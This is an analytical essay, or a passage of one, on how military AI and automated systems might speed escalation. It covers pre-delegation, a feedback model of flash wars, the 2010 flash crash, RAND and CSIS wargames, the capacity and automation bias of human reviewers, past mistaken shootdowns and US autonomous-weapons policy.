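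It makes sense that preemptive war is rare if war usually does great harm even to the side that strikes first. F is then close to S, and the threshold is close to 100%. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, makes a similar argument and adds that smaller first-strike advantages can still contribute to other wars by narrowing the range of settlements both sides would accept. Some researchers think offensive advantages greatly affect the risk of war in general. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, describes an influential version of this argument by Robert Jervis, who held that technology, geography and politics can make attacking easier and more effective, which tends to make wars more likely.

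Reiter's count is good evidence against the view that fear of attack regularly turns tense situations into wars. It is weaker evidence about very short deadlines, because all three of his cases developed over days or weeks and so don't show what leaders do when they have ten minutes. In 1967, for example, Israel waited about three weeks after Egypt began moving troops into Sinai, while diplomats looked for a peaceful solution, and then attacked.

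### Launch on warning and pre-delegation

AI could bring this pressure to nuclear forces even if nobody puts AI in charge of nuclear weapons. Militaries want AI partly so that they can act at "machine speed", before an opponent finishes deciding. The opponent's leaders may then fear being defeated or killed before they can think properly about nuclear use. This concern underlies Horowitz's warning about launch on warning and pre-delegation.

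Unlike launch on warning, which leaves the decision with the national leader, pre-delegation gives it to people who may know less about the wider situation. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower gave some senior American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in emergencies if they could not reach him in time.

Pre-delegation has opposite effects on the two sides of the threshold. It can lower S, because an enemy can no longer prevent retaliation by killing the leader or cutting communications. The government then has less need to strike first, and its leaders become a less attractive target. But pre-delegation also gives more people the means to start a nuclear war by mistake. An opponent who knows this has to raise its estimate of p, which may push it past its own threshold.

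The Cuban missile crisis gives an example with conventional weapons. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed that the United States should respond to such an attack by striking the missile site responsible. But the strike still needed Kennedy's approval, and he held off, which stopped the incident from going further that day.

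Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that faster conventional war will change nuclear postures much. States already plan for using nuclear weapons when they are losing badly and have little time. Leaders and militaries also like to keep control of their most destructive weapons. He acknowledges that the danger is greater where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because a conventional attack could damage nuclear command systems too.

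The type of government may also matter. An autocrat who distrusts his officers will be reluctant to pre-delegate authority to them, but Horowitz suggests that he might accept automation because it puts fewer people between him and a launch. Automation would remove the risk that an officer disobeys, but also the chance that one refuses a mistaken order.

### Second-strike confidence

Horowitz claims that how much risk states take with AI depends on their confidence in their second-strike forces, which fits the threshold well. A state's confidence that its forces would survive an attack lowers S, and a state with a low S can wait, so it gains little from a fast but unreliable system. He made a similar argument with Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019).

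Horowitz's examples give the claim some support. The United States decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber for nuclear missions, while Russia has announced Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear warhead. But Russia already has a large nuclear force, so a weak second strike alone does not explain its interest in such weapons. Horowitz attributes that interest to Russia's perceived conventional inferiority, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. If so, confidence in second-strike forces is only part of the explanation. He acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test the claim.

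AI might weaken a state's confidence that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Nuclear states hide missiles on submarines and on launchers that move by road. Drones could watch for the launchers, and software could combine their images with other intelligence almost as it arrives. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect submarines heading for the open ocean. If this worked, even a state that now feels secure might fear losing its forces in a crisis and feel pressure to use them first.

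Horowitz doubts that it would work reliably. After finding a launcher, the attacker must send its position to a weapon, and the launcher may move before the weapon arrives. The attacker also has to find nearly all of the launchers at once, while the defender tries to hide them. Underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly through water, and watching even a few passages would take a very large number of sensors. Better software alone would not remove these obstacles, because they also depend on batteries, communications and the speed of weapons.

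In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report the worry that AI far more capable than people could find submarines and mobile launchers or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. They also report James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such efforts. They point out that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, might make states quick to use force in a crisis. Europeans before 1914 were wrong about the advantage of attacking, but their belief still affected their plans. A state may therefore need to convince its opponent that it cannot find the opponent's missiles, which is hard to prove without revealing what its sensors can do.

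## How automated systems can escalate against each other before people intervene

In Schelling's account of reciprocal fear, a crisis gets worse because each government keeps revising its estimate of what the other is about to do. Automated systems could get into a similar spiral without any such estimates if each responded to the other's last action with a slightly stronger one.

### A feedback model

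Suppose two automated systems take turns. Each answers the other's last action at k times its strength, and each answer takes t seconds. People need L seconds to notice the exchange, understand it and stop it. About L/t answers come before they do, so:

intensity when people intervene = starting intensity × k^(L/t)

The table shows the result if each answer takes one second and the starting intensity is 1.

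| Strength of each answer (k) | People intervene after 10 seconds | After 30 seconds | After 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 17 | about 300 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 237 | about 56,000 |

With k = 1.1, each response is 10% stronger than the last. At one response per second, the exchange is about 300 times as intense after a minute as it was at the start. With k = 0.9, it has practically stopped by then. Speed is therefore dangerous only when each response is stronger than the last. If responses come every half second, a minute multiplies intensity by about 93,000 when k is 1.1, while the exchange with k = 0.9 dies out in half the time. If they come every 20 seconds, only three fit into the first minute, and intensity rises by about a third even with k = 1.1.

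One side's restraint can stop an escalation if it outweighs the other side's aggression. If one side answers each action at 1.3 times its strength and the other at 0.7 times, each pair of answers multiplies intensity by 0.91 and the exchange fades. If the restrained side answers at 0.9 times instead, intensity rises more than a hundredfold in a minute.

Nobody has measured k for real weapons, and measuring it would be hard because it depends on how the receiving side judges strength. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND study, concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially signals of de-escalation. A system might therefore fail to recognise a deliberately weak response as weak.

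Few designers would set k above 1 on purpose, but the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes one way k could exceed 1 anyway. If a system is built to maximise the chance of winning a battle, escalating may be its best immediate move whatever the opponent does. Two such systems would then both escalate and leave both sides worse off than if they had held back. A rule that looks harmless can also cause amplification, as one did on the American stock market in 2010.

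### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two agencies that regulate US futures and securities markets, reconstructs the sequence. The main share indices were already down more than 4% on the previous day's close, on a day when investors were worried about Greece. They then fell a further 5% to 6% in a few minutes. (The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law gives a fall of over 9% in five minutes, which seems to include the earlier losses.)

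The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund group starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| Just before 2:45:28 | High-frequency traders trade about 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. The fund group has sold about 35,000 contracts |
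| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and E-mini prices stabilise and begin to recover |
| From about 2:45 | A second shortage of buyers develops, in individual shares |
| 2:51 | The selling program stops, after selling into a rising market for several minutes |

The fund group had set its program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) describes this as "hot potato" trading, which generated a lot of volume but little net buying. The selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. At 100,000 contracts a minute, for example, the 9% rule calls for selling 9,000. If traders pass the same contracts around twice as often, it calls for selling 18,000,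 although no new buyer has appeared.

According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* (2010), investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 E-mini contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000. Buy orders for the E-mini fell to about 1% of their level that morning.

According to the official account quoted by Drum (2010), "prices stabilized" after the five-second pause. The pause was too short for a fund manager to work out what was going wrong, but it stopped the trades that the programs were reacting to and gave other traders time to enter buy orders. In terms of the model, it briefly lowered k and gave people almost no extra time. Prices might have turned without the pause, and a single event is not enough to rule that out. Still, the fund group's program sold roughly another 40,000 contracts after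 the pause, while prices were rising, so its selling alone does not explain the fall.

Pauses made things worse in individual shares. The futures exchange had stopped everybody at once, but market-makers, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, stopped separately while others kept trading. Their automated systems stopped, as designed, when prices moved beyond set limits. With these firms gone, sellers could find hardly any buyers. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

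Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that the official findings left some people in the industry unconvinced. People also disagree about how much blame the high-frequency traders deserve. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls their algorithms the primary drivers of the crash. Trading records show that 16 high-frequency accounts handled almost a third of that day's E-mini volume, but rarely held more than 3,000 contracts long or short and traded much as they had on the three days before. If so, the crash did not require a malfunction or unusual behaviour by these programs, whose ordinary rules were enough to make it worse once conditions had become unusual.

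### How far the comparison with war holds

Military systems could have similar problems. Each side's engineers can test their own system, but not against an opponent's secret software, so a rule that works well in trials may amplify an exchange in the field. A system could also treat a by-product of the exchange as new information, as the selling program did with trading volume. For example, a radar operator who sees an opponent's radars switch on may be seeing a reaction to his own.

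Understanding such an exchange may take far longer than stopping it. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives the release date of the final findings as 30 September, almost five months after the crash. The investigators could demand records from American firms, but two governments in a crisis would each have only their own records and a strong reason to distrust the other's explanation.

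War differs from financial markets in some ways that make it look more dangerous. The exchange could pause every E-mini trader, but no authority can pause both armies, which is a problem for any attempt to copy trading halts. The sinking of a ship also can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel a trade. Opponents may disagree about how far a conflict has escalated, because they have no single measure of it that everyone can see, as traders do with a price.

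Other differences make runaway escalation look less likely in war than in markets. Programs can trade the same contract thousands of times, but a missile can be used only once. A computer order also reaches a market almost instantly, while an aircraft squadron may need hours to get within range. The crash is therefore good evidence that automated systems can amplify each other's actions faster than people can understand them, but weak evidence about how often weapons would do so.

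### RAND's wargame

In the 2020 RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming*, *Thinking Machines* lead author Yuna Huh Wong explains that the study used a wargame to explore whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if people make decisions at machine speed. The game was set in a future East Asia where China was the strongest power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all four had AI and autonomous weapons.

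An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the game move by move. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The attack had only a limited effect because the carrier had been modernised so little. American and Japanese ships then exercised around the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to act fully autonomously, while China only watched. China's AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side did not understand the purpose of this move, and the blockade failed.

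China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. "It was a different game after that", Wong recalled. China fired missiles at the allied fleet, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China then declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

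One of RAND's main takeaways is that the speed of the autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account attributes the escalation to AI decisions that the other side could not interpret, such as the one-ship blockade, and to the low psychological barrier to attacking a craft with nobody on board. It does not trace any particular move to speed. China may have seen the unmanned ships and aircraft as low-risk targets, but the allies responded to their destruction by sinking a manned submarine. This part of the game fits the definition of inadvertent escalation well, but it is much weaker evidence of an exchange too fast for anyone to stop.

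According to RAND, the allies' moves were less escalatory because they relied mainly on human decisions and risked mostly machines. China relied more on machine decisions and still had many people on its ships, so its moves were harder to control and its losses were harder to accept. But the allies' caution also let China choose when to escalate.

Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve. This may deter an opponent, but it also leaves people less chance to intervene if an incident follows.

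This was a single exploratory game, and a different group of players might have stopped at the cargo ship. RAND had no matching game without autonomous systems, so nobody can say how much of the escalation those systems caused. Repeating a game helps show how much its outcome depends on the players. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran a later RAND exercise on advanced AI four times.

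### The CSIS experiment

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued that earlier claims about AI and escalation rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames, so they set out to test those claims with an experiment in early 2023.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises with 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group was told how capable Purple's AI was.

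Purple followed a script that had it escalate regardless of what the players did. In the first round, the players responded to a crisis between Purple and Orange. In the second, Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base, and half got through, killing four Green military advisers. In the third, Purple used conventional weapons against targets in Orange and Green, including Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

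Most comparisons showed no statistically significant difference between the groups. They chose similar mixes of diplomatic, economic and military measures in the first round, and later gave similar estimates of nuclear risk. The exception was in the third round, when the group that did not know Purple's AI capabilities chose a more aggressive conventional response. Its players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", to make up for what they did not know.

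An earlier hint of the same pattern came in the first round, when 60% of the uninformed group's choices were at level three on a six-point escalation scale, compared with 36% of the informed group's. The informed players chose the mildest options more often. CSIS interprets this to mean that the uninformed players applied more pressure to find out what Purple's systems could do. A government could therefore escalate because it does not know what an opponent's AI can do, even if that AI never acts.

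CSIS concludes that its results run against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but this goes further than the experiment allows. The experiment compared knowledge with uncertainty, and both groups faced an opponent with AI, so there was no group without AI for comparison. The groups were also small, with about 15 people in each, so a comparison of averages would usually detect only a large difference, of about one standard deviation or more. CSIS calls for more players, more levels of AI capability and more participants from outside the United States.

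The exercise also could not have produced a flash war. People made every choice for Green, and Purple's script did not react to them, so there was no feedback to measure. The exercise does show how experienced officials behave when they have time to talk. Both groups looked for diplomatic ways out. Players in the informed group discussed attacking the part of Purple's network that supported decisions, partly to slow the crisis down and give people a chance to respond.

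CSIS gives another reason to doubt the risk of flash wars. Because wars are rare, software that learns from past data should treat one as unlikely and look for a more ordinary explanation of events such as extra surveillance flights. This argument is reasonable for software that predicts an opponent's intentions, but it doesn't apply to a system programmed to fire back when fired on, because that system doesn't predict whether war is likely.

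### What limits the pace of fighting

The main objection to the flash-war claim is that most fighting cannot happen at machine speed, however quickly computers decide. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs about 33 minutes to travel 500 kilometres. If each side waits for the other's missile to land before it answers, t is about 2,000 seconds, which gives people who need a minute to intervene plenty of time. Reinforcements take even longer to arrive, so a fast exchange can involve only the forces already within range.

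But an automated system could respond to the launch instead of waiting for the missile to land, which is the conventional counterpart of launch on warning. In that case, t may shrink to the few seconds it takes to detect a launch and fire. Dozens of missiles could be in the air before the first one arrives, and their crews may have no way to call them back. The long flight time then delays the damage without limiting the number of launches.

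Ammunition sets a firmer limit, though it may not be a low one. Suppose two warships carry 90 missiles each and the exchange starts with one missile, with k = 1.1 and one answer a second. They would run out after about half a minute, well before the exchange reached the 300-fold increase in the table. By then they would have fired about 180 missiles at each other, and their governments would find it hard to treat that as a minor incident.

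The other objection is Horowitz's. He argues that many predictions of AI-driven escalation assume that states will act against their own interests. Militaries want systems that work, they test them strictly, and difficulty in validating AI has already slowed its adoption in the American armed forces. A government is therefore unlikely to knowingly field a system that amplifies escalation. But it could still do so unknowingly. In the flash crash, the market-makers' systems did what their designers intended and still made the crash worse.

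### Where those limits are weak

Some defensive systems already act too fast for a person to approve each shot. Active protection systems on armoured vehicles try to intercept incoming anti-tank rockets, and the Aegis system does something similar for ships. These systems create little feedback, so k is close to zero, because an interception gives the attacker's system nothing new to respond to. Feedback increases if the defender links the same sensors to a gun that fires back at the place the rocket came from. Misidentification is a separate danger, because a system that mistakes an airliner for an attacker may start an exchange.

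Distance offers little protection in close-range drone combat, because a drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres in ten seconds. If both sides have groups of drones in the same area that attack whatever attacks them, the groups could exchange several attacks before a supervisor understands what started the fight. But an attack drone usually destroys itself when it strikes, so each side soon runs out of drones nearby and has to bring up more. This limits the size of the first clash and gives people a chance to stop before the next one. The greater risk may be that the fighting spreads from unmanned craft to people, as it did in RAND's game.

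Flight time and ammunition don't slow electronic warfare. A jammer can drown out a radio signal, the radio can switch frequency, and the jammer can follow, without a person involved. Transmitter power limits how strong the signals can get. More seriously, jamming may cut the link between a system and its supervisor. For a system with a human on the loop, that raises L, the time people need to intervene, while the exchange continues.

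### Automated cyber response between states

A flash war is probably most likely to start in cyber operations, because attack and defence both take place in software. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article argues that when attackers use automated tools, defenders have to let machines respond too, since waiting for human approval would cause critical delays. As with active protection, the danger depends on what the response does. Blocking traffic or disconnecting an infected computer protects the defender and gives the attacker little to retaliate against, but disabling the server that the attack seems to come from is a new attack, and a government may see it as one.

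An automated response may also hit the wrong country, because attackers often route their operations through other people's computers. In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, told Wired that the National Security Agency was working on a program called MonsterMind that could strike back automatically. He warned that an attacker could disguise an attack's source and so direct the retaliation at somebody else. The feedback model has only two players, but a misdirected response could bring in a third whose own systems then react.

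Experience with cyber conflict so far is more reassuring. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considers 48 propositions about it collected by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. One is that cyber conflict moves at network speed tactically but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. Another is that it has escalated within cyberspace but not yet out of it. Lohn also lists the time an attack takes as an advantage for defenders. An automated system can retaliate within seconds only if it already has a way into the opponent's network, and finding one may take much longer than the retaliation itself.

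AI could weaken this limit by finding ways in faster, and states can prepare access years before they need it. An exchange could then continue until one side had used up its prepared attacks, the equivalent of running out of ammunition. Lohn notes that many past cyberattacks have also had small or reversible effects, though he calls his assessments preliminary. People planned most of the past operations, so the record is weak evidence of how two automated systems would behave if both had permission to retaliate.

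A fast exchange could also cause a slower and more dangerous crisis. Players in the CSIS exercise worried that attacking an opponent's communications would leave the opponent's software working with outdated information and make bad advice worse. If an automated cyber exchange damaged a network that also carried nuclear warnings, leaders might still have time to decide, but they would have less information to check whether an attack was coming.

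## When human approval works as a check and when it becomes a formality

Governments often answer worries about machine speed by promising that a person will approve each use of force, without specifying what that person must do before approving. An officer who presses a button after three seconds is as much a human in the loop as one who studies a radar track for three minutes, but is unlikely to catch a mistake.

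### What a real check needs

A reviewer needs enough time to examine each recommendation. The time available depends on both how many recommendations arrive and how fast the threat is moving.

The reviewer also needs information from a source other than the system that made the recommendation. If software labels a building a barracks and the reviewer sees only the label and the photograph it was based on, his agreement adds little. Petrov could doubt the Soviet satellite alarm in 1983 partly because he had his own idea of what an American attack would look like.

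Refusal has to be within the reviewer's authority, and it has to stop the action. It also has to be safe for the reviewer's career. Suppose an officer thinks there is a chance q that a recommendation is wrong. His superiors will blame him by an amount B if he approves a wrong one, and by R if he refuses a right one. If he cares only about blame, he refuses when:

q × B > (1 − q) × R

A human approver may be penalized for approving a bad target or for refusing a good one. If the two penalties are equal, he refuses when he thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for refusing a good target is four times as large, he refuses only when he thinks the chance of error is above 80%. If the penalty for approving a bad target is four times as large, he refuses whenever he thinks that chance is above 20%, and may hold up responses to real threats.

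In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, issued a memo telling his department to approve counter-drone equipment faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, anyone who rejects a request must now sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Speed matters because a base that is still waiting for approval may have no defence against drones, but an official with doubts may now find it easier to approve a request than to refuse it. The memo covers the supply of equipment and leaves the rules for using it unchanged.

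### Eighty recommendations an hour

Suppose a system makes 80 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes three minutes. (These figures are illustrative.)

officers needed = recommendations per hour × minutes per check ÷ 60 = 80 × 3 ÷ 60 = 4

Four officers is the minimum, and that assumes nobody ever pauses. If recommendations arrive at random and some checks take longer than others, four officers will keep falling further behind. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 1 minute 40 seconds with five officers and 26 seconds with six.

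When 80 recommendations arrive each hour, one officer working alone has 45 seconds for each. If he spends three minutes on each, he finishes 20 an hour and the backlog grows by 60 an hour. He could also spend three minutes on each of the 20 riskiest and approve the rest unread.

To compare these choices, suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, which is four an hour. Suppose also that a three-minute check catches 90% of errors, that a 45-second check catches 30%, and that three of the four errors are among the 20 recommendations that look riskiest.

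| One hour of work | Errors caught | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|
| Four officers, three minutes for each | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| One officer, 45 seconds for each | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| One officer, three minutes for the 20 riskiest | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The lone officer catches more than twice as many errors by reading 20 of the 80 recommendations and leaving the other 60 unread as he does by glancing at all 80. But a rule that demands human approval each time may push him towards glancing, because it lets him report that a person looked at every recommendation.

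Checking only the riskiest cases requires somebody to be able to identify them. If the software that makes the recommendations also ranks their risk, it may rank its own mistakes as safe. If errors were spread evenly across all cases, the 20 cases checked each hour would contain one error on average, and the officer would catch 0.9 an hour, fewer than by glancing at every case. The organisation could also slow the system to 20 recommendations an hour, but it would then miss some real targets.

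### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgment even when the machine is more reliable.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, tested both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had five untimed practice rounds, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds, in which some pictures showed only part of the aircraft. In most of the timed rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from an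 AI or a human analyst that was randomly right or wrong, and could then change their answer.

People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those with a little more tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Participants were more likely to change their answers when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. The study provides less evidence about experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered its questions about AI correctly.

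In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took part in the same experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
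| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it is wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first two rates of following wrong advice, 9.0% and 3.9%, look low because they seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. The other two, 18.2% and 8.3%, come from a statistical model that uses only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often.

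The figures for rejecting right advice are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues say they cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people had five easy rounds each, with AI advice in about 45% of them, which makes about 1,580 rounds with advice in total. The published percentage is based on 1,592 rounds, so it seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. If so, the experiment does not establish Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that aversion was more common than automation bias.

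Training is a plausible explanation for the cadets' better results, but the comparison cannot establish this because the two groups differed in other ways. The public answered three years earlier, and their practice score was close to chance, which gave them good reason to take anyone's advice. The cadets also changed their answers about as often after advice from a human (6.1%) as from an AI (6.5%), so part of what looks like automation bias may be a general willingness to follow advice.

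Neither experiment isolates the effect of time pressure. Every scored round had a time limit, and the rounds also differed in how much of the aircraft was visible to participants. The cadet study doesn't report separate results for the 7-second and 10-second limits. No participant faced 80 aircraft in a row or had to explain a refusal to a superior, and these conditions may matter more than a few seconds' difference in the time limit.

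A reliable system can also make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 500 correct recommendations has little reason to expect an error in the next one.

### Four mistaken shootdowns

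Air-defence crews have shot down airliners and friendly aircraft both by trusting their systems and by ignoring correct data.

| | What the crew thought it was | Time to decide | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air flight 655, July 1988 | Iranian F-14 fighter | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 290 |
| British Tornado, March 2003 | Missile aimed at their radar | About a minute | 2 |
| US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | Ballistic missile | No clear decision to fire | 1 |
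| Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, January 2020 | Cruise missile | Ten seconds, according to an Iranian commander | 176 |

In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. According to the US Navy's investigation, the ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told Captain Will Rogers that it was descending, and one reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground.

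Rogers told his superior that he intended to fire, and the superior agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. This second approval gave no real protection because it rested on the same mistaken description. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the aircraft harmless, but his assessment did not reach Rogers.

Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's findings differ slightly, suggesting that Aegis supplied accurate data but people under stress misread or misreported it. A better display might have helped, because operators had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

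During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew had limited information about what else was in the air. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

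The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It also criticised the crew's training, which had concentrated on recognising threats instead of false alarms. A short delay would probably have saved two lives, but the crew could not have known that, and waiting could have killed them if the Tornado had been a missile.

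Commanders tightened the rules after the loss of the Tornado. Ten days later, a Patriot battery falsely detected a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" without ordering anyone to fire. The computer was in automatic mode, so it fired an interceptor, which hit an American F/A-18. Human approval had depended on keeping the launchers on standby, so the order to ready them removed that check.

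In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operators had learned to trust largely automatic software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in range, even a very low error rate could cause deaths. Better identification equipment and software that filtered out false tracks might have prevented both shootdowns.

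When Flight 752 left Tehran's airport in 2020, Iran had just fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and expected retaliation, but it had left its airspace open to airliners. According to Iran's investigators, the crew of a Tor air-defence unit near the city had moved their launcher without realigning it, which made its display wrong by about 105 degrees. The departing airliner therefore seemed to be approaching from another direction.

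The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. The rules required him to hold fire unless he had approval. He fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and then fired again.

This account comes from the state responsible for the shootdown. A Canadian government team concluded in 2021 that Iran's explanation was incomplete. The team put much of the blame on senior officials for failing to close the airspace or manage the risk, but found no evidence that they had planned the shootdown. Automation could have helped by checking the launcher's alignment and showing known civilian flights. An electronic lock could also have prevented the unit from firing without approval, but it would have left the unit defenceless if a real attack had cut its communications.

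### What American policy requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Before the revision, CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The revised text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), still does neither and keeps the broad standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

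The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

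Before development, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment, limits the time and area of an engagement, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they also need evidence from realistic tests, training for operators and clear procedures for switching functions off. A substantial change to the algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

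These approvals apply to a type of weapon, so they can take months without delaying any shot. They also leave large gaps, because the directive does not cover cyber weapons and exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. Patriot and Aegis broadly fit this description, although Patriot's record shows that defensive systems can make fatal mistakes.

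AI that recommends targets probably needs no senior review either. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt, if software finds and ranks targets but an operator selects them. The exemption assumes that the operator makes a real decision, but the directive sets no minimum time for that decision and no limit on the number of targets per operator.

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, covers notification of waivers under the directive. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, so the 2023 text may no longer be current. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to use their judgment.

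According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require a way for operators to intervene, adequate monitoring data and records of how a system selected its targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to confirm that the systems work, though the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

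Military doctrine may be moving towards less human approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting manual that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The manual describes current practice as human in the loop and presents "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as a future development, which would put people on the loop instead. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, the manual also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human control.

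### Reviewing targets in the 2026 Iran campaign

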